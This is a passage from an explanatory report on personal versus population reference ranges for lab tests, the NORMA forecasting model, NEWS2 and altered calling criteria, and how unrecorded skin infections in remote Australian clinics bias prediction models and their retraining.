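The baseline results have to come from times when the patient was well, but doctors order many tests only when they suspect something. A patient who visits a remote clinic mainly for chest infections may have ten white-cell counts on file and none taken when they were healthy. Software can apply a rule like Foy and colleagues', which keeps only outpatient tests at least 30 days from any other test, but the rule works best for people who have regular check-ups and seldom need other tests. It would discard nearly all the results of someone with diabetes whose clinic tests their blood every fortnight.

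Results also have to be comparable over time. Suppose the clinic replaces its analyser and the new one reads creatinine 8% higher. The patient with a setpoint of 70 now gets a result of about 76 with no real change, and a true rise of only 4% takes the result past the upper limit of 78. If the new machine reads 8% low, creatinine has to rise by about 22% to pass the limit. The same problem arises when a clinic tests some samples on a small device on site and sends others to a hospital laboratory. Software can't correct for the difference if the record doesn't include which machine was used. Time of day also matters for hormones such as cortisol, and Røys and colleagues kept only samples taken between 8 and 10 in the morning for several of their tests.

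The third requirement is a linked record. Many people move between communities, and a patient may have results at two clinics and a hospital that do not share files, so each sees only part of the history. The loss is small for creatinine under the empirical Bayes method, because one result already gives a range nearly as narrow as five do, but it is larger for a noisy test. A clinic with no history for a patient falls back on the population range, so the people who attend least often are still assessed against the range that fits them worst.

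Estimating the group figures locally takes a lot of data, at least 5,000 samples according to Røys and colleagues. A laboratory using one result per patient would have to pool about twelve remote centres to reach that number if each had about 420 Aboriginal patients, the average in the Northern Territory diabetes study. Borrowing the within-person variation from elsewhere is easier to defend than borrowing the group's average, at least for blood counts, because the variation was much the same across ages, sexes and self-reported racial and ethnic groups in the Boston preprint.

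### Which average to shrink towards

Shrinking a patient's baseline toward a group average requires deciding which group the patient belongs to. *The EuBIVAS Project*, a European study of creatinine variation, found that within-person variation was similar in men and women, but average creatinine differed between the sexes and between Turkish participants and those of other nationalities. Muscle and diet both affect creatinine, so these differences may be harmless. A laboratory that ignored them would give some healthy people the wrong starting baseline.

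Low neutrophil counts are a clearer case. A Black patient's result can be shrunk towards either of two UK Biobank averages for Black participants, 2.82 for Duffy-null people or 4.43 for the others. If the index of individuality for neutrophils is 0.5, in the middle of the range that Foy and colleagues found for blood counts, B is 0.8 after one result. For a Duffy-null patient whose first count is 2.0, shrinking towards 2.82 gives an estimated setpoint of 2.2, and shrinking towards 4.43 gives 2.5. The lower estimate is better because the Duffy-null difference is harmless.

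Anaemia requires the opposite choice. In the earlier example of a town where 60% of adults are anaemic, average haemoglobin is 130 g/L among well adults and 115 g/L across the whole town. Suppose haemoglobin setpoints within each group have a standard deviation of 9 g/L, and one person's results vary by 4 g/L. The table gives the expected range for a woman whose results are all 100 g/L.

| Earlier results, all 100 g/L | Shrinking towards the well adults | Shrinking towards the whole town |
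|---|---|---|
| None | 111–149 | 84–146 |
| One | 94–116 | 90–112 |
| Five | 93–110 | 92–109 |

On the first visit, the range from the well adults flags her, but the range from the whole town does not. Including ill people lowers the average and increases the between-person variation. The added variation widens the starting range and raises B from 0.84 to 0.94, so the software more readily treats her first result as her normal level.

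The choice of target population makes almost no difference by the second visit. A second haemoglobin result of 100 is not flagged even when the target is healthy adults. Haemoglobin varies so little within one person that the formula relies heavily on a single earlier reading, and it cannot distinguish a harmless low setpoint from long-standing iron deficiency. A clinic that uses this method therefore has to act on the first flag or keep comparing her with the healthy adults' range as well as her own, because her personal range will not flag her again unless her haemoglobin changes.

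## Keeping long-standing illness out of a personal baseline

A 50-year-old man's creatinine has been about 140 µmol/L for years, while most healthy adults' levels are between 51 and 99. Three earlier results of 138, 140 and 142 give him a personal range of about 123 to 157, so a new result of 150 counts as normal for him. By the usual equation, a creatinine of 140 at his age means his kidneys filter about 53 mL of blood a minute, adjusted for body size. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when that figure stays below 60 for at least 90 days. His personal range would flag a sudden worsening once he had lost roughly another 13% of his filtering, but it is based on results from when he was already ill, so his existing disease counts as normal.

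A personal baseline includes the effects of any illness the patient already had when the clinic took the samples. Where chronic disease is common, this affects a large share of patients. Shah and colleagues designed NORMA, the forecasting model mentioned earlier, partly to avoid this problem.

### How NORMA produces a range

NORMA is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. Instead of words, it processes one patient's results for one test, in order of time:

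1. An opening token (a unit of input) holds the patient's age and sex and the name of the test.
2. Each earlier result becomes a token that combines the value, the time since the previous result and a state: low, normal or high by the standard range.
3. A final token, the query, holds the time until the next result and the state of that result.
4. The network forecasts the next value, either as a bell curve or as a set of percentiles, and the middle 95% of the forecast becomes the range.

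Shah and colleagues trained NORMA on 3.4 million sequences of results from hospital records in Boston and at Stanford. During training, the query indicates whether the next result is normal, so the network learns what a patient's next value tends to be in each case. To produce a reference range, the software sets the query to "normal" whatever the patient's history.

Every "normal" example in NORMA's training data lay inside the standard range by definition. Its range for the man with kidney disease should therefore be near the top of the standard range and well below 140, so it would flag him at every test. Methods that shrink a patient's average towards a group's lose this protection as results accumulate. For the woman with a haemoglobin of 100, this had happened by the second visit. NORMA, however, applies the "normal" condition to every forecast, and its ranges stop narrowing after about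 30 results.

The protection does not cover illness that develops inside the standard range. If a man's creatinine rises steadily from 70 to 110 µmol/L over ten years, his kidneys end up filtering about 40% less blood, but every result is below the upper limit of about 115 that Shah and colleagues used for men. A forecast based on his history will tend to follow the rise and may treat 110 as expected.

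### Results in Israel, the United States and South Korea

Shah and colleagues tested NORMA on 1.45 million adults in the Israeli health service Clalit, 98,432 intensive-care patients in 208 US hospitals and 51,159 surgical patients in Seoul. They compared it with the standard population range and with a purely personal range, which extended two standard deviations either side of the patient's setpoint, calculated by Foy and colleagues' method. In Israel, they took each patient's baseline from at least five outpatient results before 2015, each at least 90 days apart, and tested on the patient's first result in 2015.

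| Share of results flagged | Population range | NORMA | Purely personal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli outpatients | 29.6% | 39.1% | 46.8% |
| US intensive care | 50.2% | 55.8% | 68.1% |
| Surgical patients in Seoul | 35.1% | 42.5% | 57.0% |

The personal range flagged 27% of the Israeli results that fell within the population range. Part of the excess arises because a personal range based on few results is too narrow. With only five earlier results, about 14% of a healthy person's later results would fall outside a margin of two standard deviations, rather than 5%. The comparison therefore used a weak form of personal range. Shah and colleagues did not test the formulas of Coşkun and of Røys and colleagues, which widen the margin when a patient has few results.

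The more useful comparison is what happened to patients whom the population range called normal and another method flagged.

| Outcome per 100 such patients | Flagged by NORMA | Flagged by personal range |
|---|---|---|
| Israel: death within ten years | 30 | 24 |
| Israel: chronic kidney disease | 46 | 39 |
| Israel: type 2 diabetes | 80 | 75 |
| US intensive care: death in hospital | 13 | 10 |
| US intensive care: sudden kidney injury | 16 | 15 |
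| US intensive care: sepsis | 17 | 18 |
| Seoul: unplanned intensive care | 31 | 25 |

NORMA's flags were more often followed by illness or death, but a clinic also needs to know how much higher the risk is for flagged patients than for unflagged ones. The results for creatinine were mixed. In Israel, 57 of every 100 patients whom only NORMA flagged for creatinine developed chronic kidney disease, compared with 34 for the personal range. In US intensive care, 7.4% of all patients with a creatinine inside the population range had a sudden kidney injury, but only 5% of those NORMA flagged did, so the flagged patients were at lower risk than average.

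Across all patients, NORMA predicted death no better than the population range did. The concordance index, which like the C statistic measures how well a method ranks patients by risk, was 0.752 for NORMA and 0.758 for the population range in Israel, 0.567 and 0.571 in US intensive care, and 0.730 and 0.731 in Seoul. Shah and colleagues argue that NORMA's value lies in the patients whom the population range misses. In Israel, 49% of the results that only NORMA flagged came from patients who later went outside the population range, after a median of 8.7 months. Some of that lead time is unsurprising, since a result near the edge of a range is more likely than others to cross it.

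Mean platelet volume, the average size of a patient's platelets, shows how the method can fail in a new place. In Israel, the population range flagged 8% of these results and NORMA flagged 88%. This test alone produced about 40% of all the flags NORMA added there. The training data included only 371 histories for this test, all from Stanford.

### Why NORMA cannot reduce flags where most people are outside the range

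In this study, a result outside the population range counted as abnormal under all three methods. The personal range and NORMA could therefore only add flags, so the population range necessarily had the lowest flag rate in the table. In a community where 60% of results are outside the standard range, every method scored this way would flag at least 60%.

Shah and colleagues also left out patients whose personal average was outside the population range, so that existing disease would not distort the personal ranges. The precaution is reasonable in a comparison of methods, but it excluded the man with a creatinine of 140 and every healthy person whose usual level is outside the range. The study therefore did not test NORMA on such patients, and any claim about how it performs for them is a prediction from its design.

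NORMA's design depends on the standard range to define "normal". Suppose a healthy Duffy-null woman has a steady white-cell count of 4.0, below the study's lower limit of 4.5. NORMA receives each of her results marked "low", forecasts what a "normal" one would be, and flags her for life, just as it does the man with kidney disease. Replacing the standard range with one for Duffy-null people would solve her problem, but the network learned "normal" from the old range, so it would probably need retraining.

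Some tests have a sound standard limit. The study's upper limit for HbA1c was 5.6%, just below the prediabetes range, so it remains meaningful in a community where diabetes is common. NORMA's usefulness elsewhere depends on whether each test has a similarly sound limit.

Methods that let a person's baseline replace the standard range can reduce flags, but they have the drawback described at the start of this section. Suppose 1,000 adults take one test. Of these, 400 have a long-standing illness that puts them outside the standard range, 200 are outside it for a harmless reason, and 400 are healthy and inside it. The table is based on the assumption that a well-calibrated personal range flags 5% of unchanged people and that NORMA adds flags at its Israeli rate of 12%.

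| Rule | Ill, outside (400) | Healthy, outside (200) | Healthy, inside (400) | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard range | 400 | 200 | 0 | 600 |
| Standard range plus NORMA | 400 | 200 | 48 | 648 |
| Personal range alone | 20 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Health standard plus personal range | 400 | 10 | 20 | 430 |

The personal range alone gives by far the fewest flags, but it misses 380 of the 400 ill people. The method in the last row works only if someone has already confirmed that the 200 people are healthy, with checks like those that identified the Duffy-null blood type as harmless. Past results cannot confirm this, because both groups have been outside the standard range for years.

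### The second oxygen scale in British hospitals

Hospitals faced the same problem with vital signs long before anyone applied AI to it. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to detect patients who are getting worse. Nurses score breathing rate, oxygen saturation (the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen), blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature from 0 to 3 each, add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen, and total the points. A total of 5 or more, or a 3 on any single measure, triggers an urgent review.

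Some people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, retain carbon dioxide. Too much oxygen can make this worse, so doctors aim for a blood oxygen saturation of 88–92%. On the original National Early Warning Score (NEWS), any saturation of 91% or below scores 3. A patient who is stable at 90% would therefore trigger an urgent review at every check, and would score 5 in total on extra oxygen, even if every other sign were normal. In 2017 the Royal College of Physicians published a revised score, NEWS2, with a second oxygen scale for these patients. The cut-offs appear in a chart from the General Medical Council (2023).

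| Points | Scale 1 | Scale 2, saturation too low | Scale 2, too high while on oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% or more | 88–92% | – |
| 1 | 94–95% | 86–87% | 93–94% |
| 2 | 92–93% | 84–85% | 95–96% |
| 3 | 91% or less | 83% or less | 97% or more |

Scale 2 moves the limit for low oxygen but still has one, so a saturation of 83% scores 3 however long the patient has lived with low oxygen. It also adds a warning against too much oxygen, which Scale 1 lacks. The Royal College allows Scale 2 only for patients with respiratory failure confirmed by a blood-gas test, during this admission or an earlier one. A competent clinician has to make the decision and record it in the notes, and all other patients stay on Scale 1. The College is similarly cautious about confusion, which scores 3 when new and nothing when long-standing. If staff don't know which it is, they should assume it is new.

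#### What the second scale gained and lost

Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*, recalculated both versions of the score for 251,266 adult admissions to five hospitals in Oxford and Portsmouth. They checked whether each set of observations reached 5 points and whether the patient died within the next 24 hours. To simulate a mistake, they also applied Scale 2 to patients who had no reason to be scored on it.

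| Patients | Share of sets before a death scoring 5 or more: NEWS / with Scale 2 | Share of other sets scoring 5 or more: NEWS / with Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Documented respiratory failure of this type (1,394 admissions) | 90.7% / 80.9% | 42.2% / 31.2% |
| At risk of it, by diagnosis code (48,898) | 78.5% / 73.2% | 17.6% / 19.4% |
| Neither (202,094) | 72.0% / 73.5% | 6.4% / 12.6% |

In the patients it was meant for, Scale 2 removed about a quarter of the false alarms but missed about twice as many observations that preceded a death. In patients at risk but without a documented diagnosis, it missed more of these observations and did not reduce false alarms. In the last group it doubled the false alarms, mainly because it adds points for oxygen saturations that are healthy for people on oxygen.

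These results don't settle whether Scale 2 is worth having. Pimentel and colleagues could not measure whether it stops staff giving too much oxygen, which is its other purpose. Only 159 of the patients with documented failure died in hospital, and 77% of that group had at least one reading above 92% while breathing ordinary air, so their low oxygen was often less constant than the scale assumes. *National early warning score (NEWS) and the new alternative SpO2 scale* describes a study of 2,600 emergency patients in which the score worked best when Scale 2 was used for everyone with COPD, whether or not they had confirmed respiratory failure. In a study of 942 similar patients, the original score did reasonably well.

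#### Patients on the wrong scale

A reset limit must also be applied to the right patients. Asfour, Saeed and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the use of the NEWS2 SpO2 Scales in COPD patients*, audited 53 patients with COPD at Leicester Royal Infirmary in May and June 2022. About 30% were on the wrong scale, including 28% of those on Scale 1 and 31% of those on Scale 2. Few had been given an arterial blood-gas test, which is the best evidence for choosing a scale. The sample is small, but these medical wards had a national rule to follow, and a remote clinic without a blood-gas machine would find that rule harder to apply.

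Software can make such mistakes routine. In *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, a study of a British respiratory unit, the calculation used Scale 2 for every set of observations labelled "Chronic Respiratory Disease". That is safe only if whoever attached the label followed the blood-gas rule, because many patients with chronic respiratory disease should have normal oxygen levels.

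### Altered calling criteria in Australia and New Zealand

Australian hospitals have medical emergency teams that respond when a patient's vital signs cross set limits. A doctor can change the limits for one patient, for example by allowing a faster pulse before staff must call the team. The doctor usually relies on clinical judgement of what is normal for the patient, without a confirming test, so the changed limits are closer to a personal baseline than Scale 2 is.

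Baylis, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) studied 14,159 admissions through a Melbourne emergency department in 2019. Of these, 725 had altered limits, mostly for a fast pulse or fast breathing. After adjustment, these patients had 3.1 times the odds of an emergency call, twice the odds of unplanned intensive care and 3.9 times the odds of death within 72 hours. Crouch, Trahair and Aitken (2021), in *The use of altered rapid response calling criteria*, found altered limits in 768 of 45,912 admissions to a referral hospital. Cardiac arrests occurred in 0.9% of those patients, compared with 0.2% of all admissions.

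Both studies show that patients with altered limits are more likely than others to deteriorate, but neither shows that the alterations caused the harm. Doctors alter limits for older patients with more illnesses, who would have done worse anyway, and statistical adjustment removes only part of that difference. Still, a looser limit by design means that staff call the team only at a more extreme value. A confirming test or more frequent checks could reduce the risk, and Baylis and colleagues suggest that some patients with altered limits need a senior doctor's involvement and more frequent observations.

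The alterations did not clearly save work either. Monash Health Library's *Modifications to MET Call Criteria* (2024), a review of this research, includes a study from Toowoomba, Queensland, where 271 of 4,009 patients had altered limits and needed emergency team calls as often as the others. Adverse events affected 93% of those who crossed their altered limits and 4% of those who did not. The Toowoomba researchers took this as a sign of danger, but it could equally mean that the new limits separated sick patients from stable ones well, or that they triggered calls too late to prevent harm. In Launceston, Tasmania, altered limits did not reduce repeat calls, and patients who had them were more likely to die in hospital.

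By contrast, Sprogis, Street and Currey (2021), in *Modifications to medical emergency team activation criteria and implications for patient safety*, found no link between altered limits and harm at two Melbourne hospitals. But they examined 430 patients on a single day, and only 26 had altered limits, too few to rule out a serious effect.

*Moving the goal posts* (2018), guidance from New Zealand's Health Quality & Safety Commission, allows doctors to reset limits when a chronic disease or a medicine keeps a patient's vital signs outside the normal range. It also warns that staff detect deterioration later when a patient has two or more altered limits. A personal baseline for every blood test would alter dozens of limits at once.

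Changing limits across a whole hospital can affect some groups more than others. Monash Health Library summarises a New Zealand study of one hospital's modified version of the national score, which found that returning to the unmodified score would have reduced emergency team triggers, particularly among Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand. Fewer triggers would not necessarily be an improvement.

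### Reporting change and illness separately

If a man's creatinine is usually 140, a clinic needs to compare each new result with both his usual level and a healthy level. His usual level can include every past result, but the healthy level must not depend on his past results or his neighbours'. If his baseline included only results that met a health standard, he would have no baseline, and he is the patient for whom a rise to 180 matters most. Software that merges the two comparisons into a single "normal" or "abnormal" label loses one of them.

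| | Close to the patient's usual level | Different from the usual level |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets the health standard** | No flag | Changed: look for a cause or repeat the test |
| **Does not meet it** | Unhealthy, unchanged: check that treatment is in place | Unhealthy and changed: review first |

If the man's result were 150, his report would read "unhealthy, unchanged" and list his usual range of 123 to 157 and the filtering rate used to judge his health. A Duffy-null patient with a steady neutrophil count of 1.3 would get no flag, because the blood type test justifies a different standard. If the count fell to 0.9, both the health label and the comparison with the patient's usual range could change.

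The health standard should come from outside the patient's record wherever one exists. For kidney disease, it can be a filtering rate below 60, confirmed after 90 days, which Shah and colleagues used to decide who had developed the disease. This standard is imperfect because the filtering rate is estimated from creatinine, which also depends on muscle. Where no standard exists, as with lung volumes or C-reactive protein among the Tsimane, the report should describe the health part as unknown and show the patient's position on the standard range. Marking the result "normal" because it has not changed would hide the uncertainty and any disease.

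Some values are dangerous for everyone. Very high potassium can stop the heart, even in a patient with kidney disease whose potassium is always raised, so no personal baseline should silence that alert. Scale 2 keeps such a limit for oxygen saturation at 83%. The New Zealand hospital group Southern Cross Healthcare lets doctors adjust a patient's limits, and its policy also lists triggers for an emergency call, including any observation in the most extreme zone of the chart, a sudden fall in oxygen saturation below 90%, and serious staff concern about a patient who meets none of the other criteria. The Royal College likewise tells staff to seek help when they are concerned, whatever the score. An AI system needs to let nurses do the same, since they may notice an illness that the software treats as the patient's usual state.

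The record of each altered limit should include the reason for it, the test that supports that reason, the approver's name and a review date. Without the reason, the next clinic can't tell whether the limit reflects a harmless trait, a disease under treatment or a guess. If no reason is recorded, the safest default is to follow the College's rule for confusion and treat the abnormality as new until someone shows that it isn't.

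## What a model learns from clinics where illness goes unrecorded

Unlike haemoglobin, which a laboratory machine measures the same way however common anaemia is, skin sores get into a health record only if a clinician looks at the child's skin and writes down what is there. Where sores are common, some clinicians stop doing so. Yeoh, Anderson and colleagues (2017) call this normalisation in *Are scabies and impetigo "normalised"?* When a child comes in with another complaint, staff neither diagnose nor treat an infection that isn't life-threatening, because it is so common that they regard it as normal. Many predictive models take their labels from health records, and a model trained on records like these learns to classify many ill children as healthy.

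### Skin infections at two hospitals in Western Australia

Impetigo, or skin sores, is a bacterial infection of the skin's surface. Scabies is an infestation with a burrowing mite, and scratching lets bacteria in. Both are treatable, but untreated sores can lead to blood and bone infections and kidney inflammation, and may contribute to rheumatic heart disease.

Yeoh and colleagues studied children admitted to hospital in Broome and Port Hedland, which serve the Kimberley and Pilbara regions in the north of the state. Between October 2015 and January 2016, a study doctor at each hospital used a photographic guide to each infection to examine the skin of children admitted for any reason, 158 in all. For comparison, the researchers read the charts of all 77 children admitted in November 2014, when only the regular staff had examined patients.

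| | Examined by study doctor (158 children) | Recorded in ordinary charts (77 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Impetigo | 49.4% | 19.5% |
| Impetigo with crusts or pus | 27.8% | 15.6% |
| Scabies | 8.2% | 0% |
| Head lice | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Tinea, a fungal infection | 8.2% | 2.6% |
| Any of these infections | 53.2% | 22.1% |
| Treatment specifically for a skin infection | 31.6% | 5.2% |

Of the ordinary charts, 54.5% recorded no skin findings, normal or abnormal. Staff also missed sores in children without skin complaints. Among the examined children admitted for reasons unrelated to skin infection, 35.5% had impetigo.

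The two groups were different children, seen a year apart. The study doctors recruited only 43.8% of the children admitted during their period because they weren't always on the ward; no family they approached refused. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children made up 74% of the examined group and 65% of the chart group. This difference could matter because the reported odds ratio implies that about 65% of the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children examined had impetigo, compared with 5% of the others. At those rates, about 44% of the chart group would have had it, still more than double the 19.5% recorded.

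The examination also counted flat, dry sores that were already healing, which a busy doctor could reasonably leave out. The gap is smaller for sores with crusts or pus. On the other hand, an outbreak of kidney inflammation had prompted a regional skin health campaign by mid-2014, so staff may have been more alert than usual in the month the charts come from. Some staff probably noticed sores without recording them, but the low treatment rate suggests that they often left them untreated too.

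A diagnosis recorded in one document may be missing from another. Of 48 children in Broome treated for a skin infection during the study, only 31 had it in their discharge letter, so training a model on discharge letters would leave out another third of the cases.

#### Normalisation or lack of training

Yeoh and colleagues inferred normalisation from the gap rather than measuring it directly. Interviews in the Pilbara partly support them. For *Talking skin* (2019), Amgarth-Duff, Hendrickx and colleagues interviewed 15 parents and carers, 14 health practitioners and 19 community service providers in 2014 and 2015, and found that people considered skin infections normal. But few of the practitioners could correctly diagnose or grade sores from photographs. A practitioner who can't tell scabies from infected eczema may leave the same blank in the chart as one who has stopped noticing skin infections.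 Lack of time has this effect too. Yeoh and colleagues cite a hospital in Taiwan where emergency doctors missed scabies in 72 of 111 patients, and overcrowding was one of the likely reasons.

Some remote clinics do record skin infections. In *Clinic Attendances during the First 12 Months of Life for Aboriginal Children*, Kearns, Clucas and colleagues (2013) reviewed the clinic records of 320 children born between 2001 and 2006 in five East Arnhem Land communities in the Northern Territory. The children had a median of 21 clinic visits in their first year, and 84% had at least one visit with scabies or skin sores recorded as a reason. According to Gramp and Gramp (2021), in *Scabies in remote Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander populations in Australia*, the Northern Territory collects better data on scabies than the other states and territories. A model trained on records from several of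 these jurisdictions could therefore mistake better record-keeping for a higher rate of disease.

### How missing diagnoses distort a model

Suppose a developer trains a model on charts like those from November 2014 and it fits them perfectly. On average, it will predict a 20% risk of impetigo for children in wards where about 50% have it. Testing the model on more charts from the same hospitals would not reveal the error, because about 20% of those children also have impetigo on record.

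Scoring models against the charts would also penalise a better model. Of 1,000 children, about 494 have impetigo, but only 195 have it on record. A perfect detector would flag all 494, and 299 of those flags would be scored as false alarms. A model that flagged only the 195 recorded cases would get a perfect score while missing 60% of the children with impetigo. Recalibrating on the clinic's labels would fit either model more closely to what the staff wrote.

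Staff are more likely to examine the skin of a child who comes in about their skin. A model trained on their notes could therefore give a child with pneumonia a risk of impetigo close to zero, although about a third of the children admitted for unrelated reasons had it. Multiplying every child's risk by the same number can't correct this error. If staff missed sores at random, the model would still rank the children correctly, and multiplying each risk by about 2.5 would correct the estimates.

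#### The cost measured in the UK Biobank

*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with blood tests. The UK Biobank tested all its participants at enrolment between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test, so the researchers could compare the results of 186,449 people with their health records. They trained models on the same information about each person, using either recorded diagnoses or the enrolment blood results as labels. Each model chose the 10% of people without a diagnosis whom it rated most worth testing.

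| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a result in the disease range who had no record of the condition | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Of these, share whose records showed it within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Shortfall in unrecorded cases found by the model trained on diagnoses | 26% | 23% | 29% |

Finding one case of anaemia took 11 tests with the model trained on blood results and 15 with the model trained on diagnoses, compared with 33 if clinics had tested people at random. A model trained on incomplete records is therefore still useful, but it finds fewer of the people doctors have overlooked.

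The test data mattered as much as the training data. Jeong and colleagues also trained a model to predict who would receive a diagnosis in the next five years. Among the boosted-tree models for anaemia, it ranked first when they scored the models against later diagnoses and last when they scored them against haemoglobin at enrolment. A developer with only the records would have picked the worst of these models for finding anaemia.

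Some of the unrecorded results were not missed illness. A doctor may decide that a borderline value needs no diagnosis, and only 26% of the people with unrecorded anaemia who gave blood again a few years later were still in the anaemic range. But the gap between the models widened to 48% when the researchers counted only haemoglobin below 110 g/L, so borderline results don't explain the gap.

Perhaps unexpectedly, anaemia was more likely to be recorded for people in the most deprived areas and for non-white participants than for others. For diabetes, the model trained on diagnoses found only 32% of the unrecorded cases among non-white participants. The model trained on blood results found 89%, largely because it selected three-quarters of that group for testing. UK Biobank participants are healthier and less deprived than the British population, so these percentages are a poor guide to a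 remote Australian clinic. The direction of the error has to be measured where the model will be used.

### Do people notice less when illness is common?

Psychologists have found that the frequency of something changes people's judgement of it in two directions. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some participants, who began to call purple dots blue. Neither warning people nor paying them to stay consistent prevented the shift. The same pattern appeared when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were ethical.

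In one experiment, researchers made blue dots more common, and participants called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. Normalisation shifts judgement in the same direction, so a nurse who sees severe sores all day might stop counting the small ones.

Research on visual search, however, suggests that staff should miss fewer sores where sores are common. In an experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports the same effect among mammogram readers, who missed cancers at 1% prevalence that readers found at 50%.

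| | When illness is rare | When illness is common |
|---|---|---|
| Concept change (Levari and colleagues) | Borderline cases count as illness | Borderline cases count as normal |
| Low-prevalence effect (visual search) | More missed cases | Fewer missed cases, more false alarms |

Feedback seems to determine which effect appears. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 laboratory professionals to identify blasts, abnormal white cells that often indicate leukaemia. Partway through, the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%. When participants were told after each answer whether they were right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell a blast, though the professionals' shift was smaller. Without feedback, neither group shifted significantly.

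A nurse in a remote clinic rarely finds out about a sore that nobody recorded, so the job resembles the experimental condition without feedback, where concept change is possible. But the evidence that it happens in clinics is weak. The effect that Levari and colleagues found with dots did not appear clearly with blood cells, and an hour of judging images is a poor model of years in a clinic.

The Western Australian charts also suggest that lenient judgement was the smaller part of the problem. About 35 of the 77 charts contained skin findings, and 17 children had an infection on record. If those 17 are all among the 35, the rate is 49%, close to the 53% that the study doctors found. Staff probably wrote about skin mainly when they saw something wrong, so the 35 children are not a representative sample. Still, most of the unrecorded sores seem to belong to children whose skin nobody described.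 Scabies is different, since none of the 35 had it on record when about three would be expected.

A model developer can act on this before the psychology is understood. A chart with no skin findings should be treated as missing information, and only an entry such as "skin examined, no sores" as a negative label. This reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because staff examine some children more readily than others.

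### When the model's output becomes the next label

Once a clinic uses a model, the model affects the records that will train its successor. If it rates a child as low risk, staff may not look at the child's skin, and the blank record becomes another negative label. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) point out that when clinicians change their decisions because of an imperfect model, they change the outcomes in future data. In a later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), they warn that updating a model can amplify its errors.

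Accurate predictions can also bias a model's next version. Suppose a model correctly identifies a child with sores as at high risk of kidney inflammation, and prompt treatment prevents it. The record now shows a high-risk child who stayed well, and an update that ignores the treatment will lower the predicted risk for similar children. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes this problem for scores that already guide care.

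Software that writes clinical notes affects the record most directly. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays, then trained a fresh copy on those reports, and repeated this for four generations. Every generation used the real X-rays. The share of reports with "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the models got worse mainly by leaving things out, which is also how normalisation harms a record.

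The experiment was deliberately extreme, because no person wrote or corrected a report after the first round, whereas hospitals usually have a doctor sign each one. Mixing real reports into the training data slowed the decline, but adding more generated reports did not.

The same problem could develop slowly enough to go unnoticed. Suppose software drafts the notes on a children's ward and leaves out one in ten of the impetigo cases that staff would have recorded, and the staff accept the drafts. If each new version trains on the previous version's notes and makes the same error, the recorded rate falls from 19.5% to 17.6% after one round and to 11.5% after five, while half the children still have sores. Each version agrees closely with the notes it learned from, so it would pass a comparison with the version before it. A comparison with the first version would reveal the fall, but not the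 30 percentage points that were missing from the recorded rate from the start.

Calibration limits this drift but does not undo it. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that bias in image and language models grows less from one round to the next when a model's outputs keep the same proportions as its training labels. On the children's ward, that would at best hold the recorded rate near 20%.

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) suggests that, before retraining, developers remove outcomes the model may have influenced. For a warning system, however, those outcomes often belong to the sickest patients, so removing them loses the most informative cases. Recording where each label came from also helps. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends this for systems that train on AI-written labels, along with random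 audits that include AI-labelled cases as well as the difficult ones sent to clinicians.

### Examining a random sample of patients

Records cannot reveal how much they leave out, so someone has to look at patients whom the records did not select. The enrolment blood tests in the UK Biobank did this for diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia. For skin infections, a clinic could proceed as follows:

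1. Draw children at random from everyone who attends, ignoring their records and the model's predictions.
2. Save a copy of what the ordinary staff have written about each child.
3. Have a trained examiner, who has seen neither the notes nor the predictions, check the child's skin against fixed written and photographic definitions.
4. Treat whatever the examiner finds, and mark the new entry as coming from the sample.
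5. Compare the examiner's findings with the saved notes.

This design improves on the Western Australian study because it compares each child's examination with that child's own notes. Examiners need fixed definitions because those who work where an illness is common may have come to see it as normal. A second examiner should see some of the children, to show how closely two trained people agree.

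Suppose the clinic examines 150 children and finds impetigo in 75, of whom 30 already had it in their notes. The prevalence is 50%, give or take 8 percentage points. Staff had recorded 40% of the cases (confidence interval about 29% to 51%), so the true number of cases is probably between 2 and 3.5 times the recorded number.

The average recording rate can hide large differences between groups. Perhaps 30 of the 75 children with sores had come about their skin, and staff recorded the sores of 25 of them (83%) but only 5 of the other 45 (11%). The correction would then be a factor of 1.2 for children who came about their skin and 9 for everyone else, and using 2.5 for both groups would be badly wrong. The factor of 9 is a rough estimate because it is based on only five recorded cases, and a clinic could improve it by examining more of the children who come in for other reasons.

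Rare conditions need larger samples. At the scabies rate found in Western Australia, 150 examinations would turn up about 12 cases, too few to estimate with any precision the share that went unrecorded.

#### Can statistics replace the examination?

*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating missing diagnoses from the records alone. The method assumes that each patient has a hidden disease stage (none, early or late) that a test reveals. If doctors rarely test one group, they tend to find its cases at a late stage. The method uses the pattern of tests and stages to estimate how many diagnoses that group would have had if doctors had tested it as often as the best-monitored group. The researchers then train the prediction model on the result.

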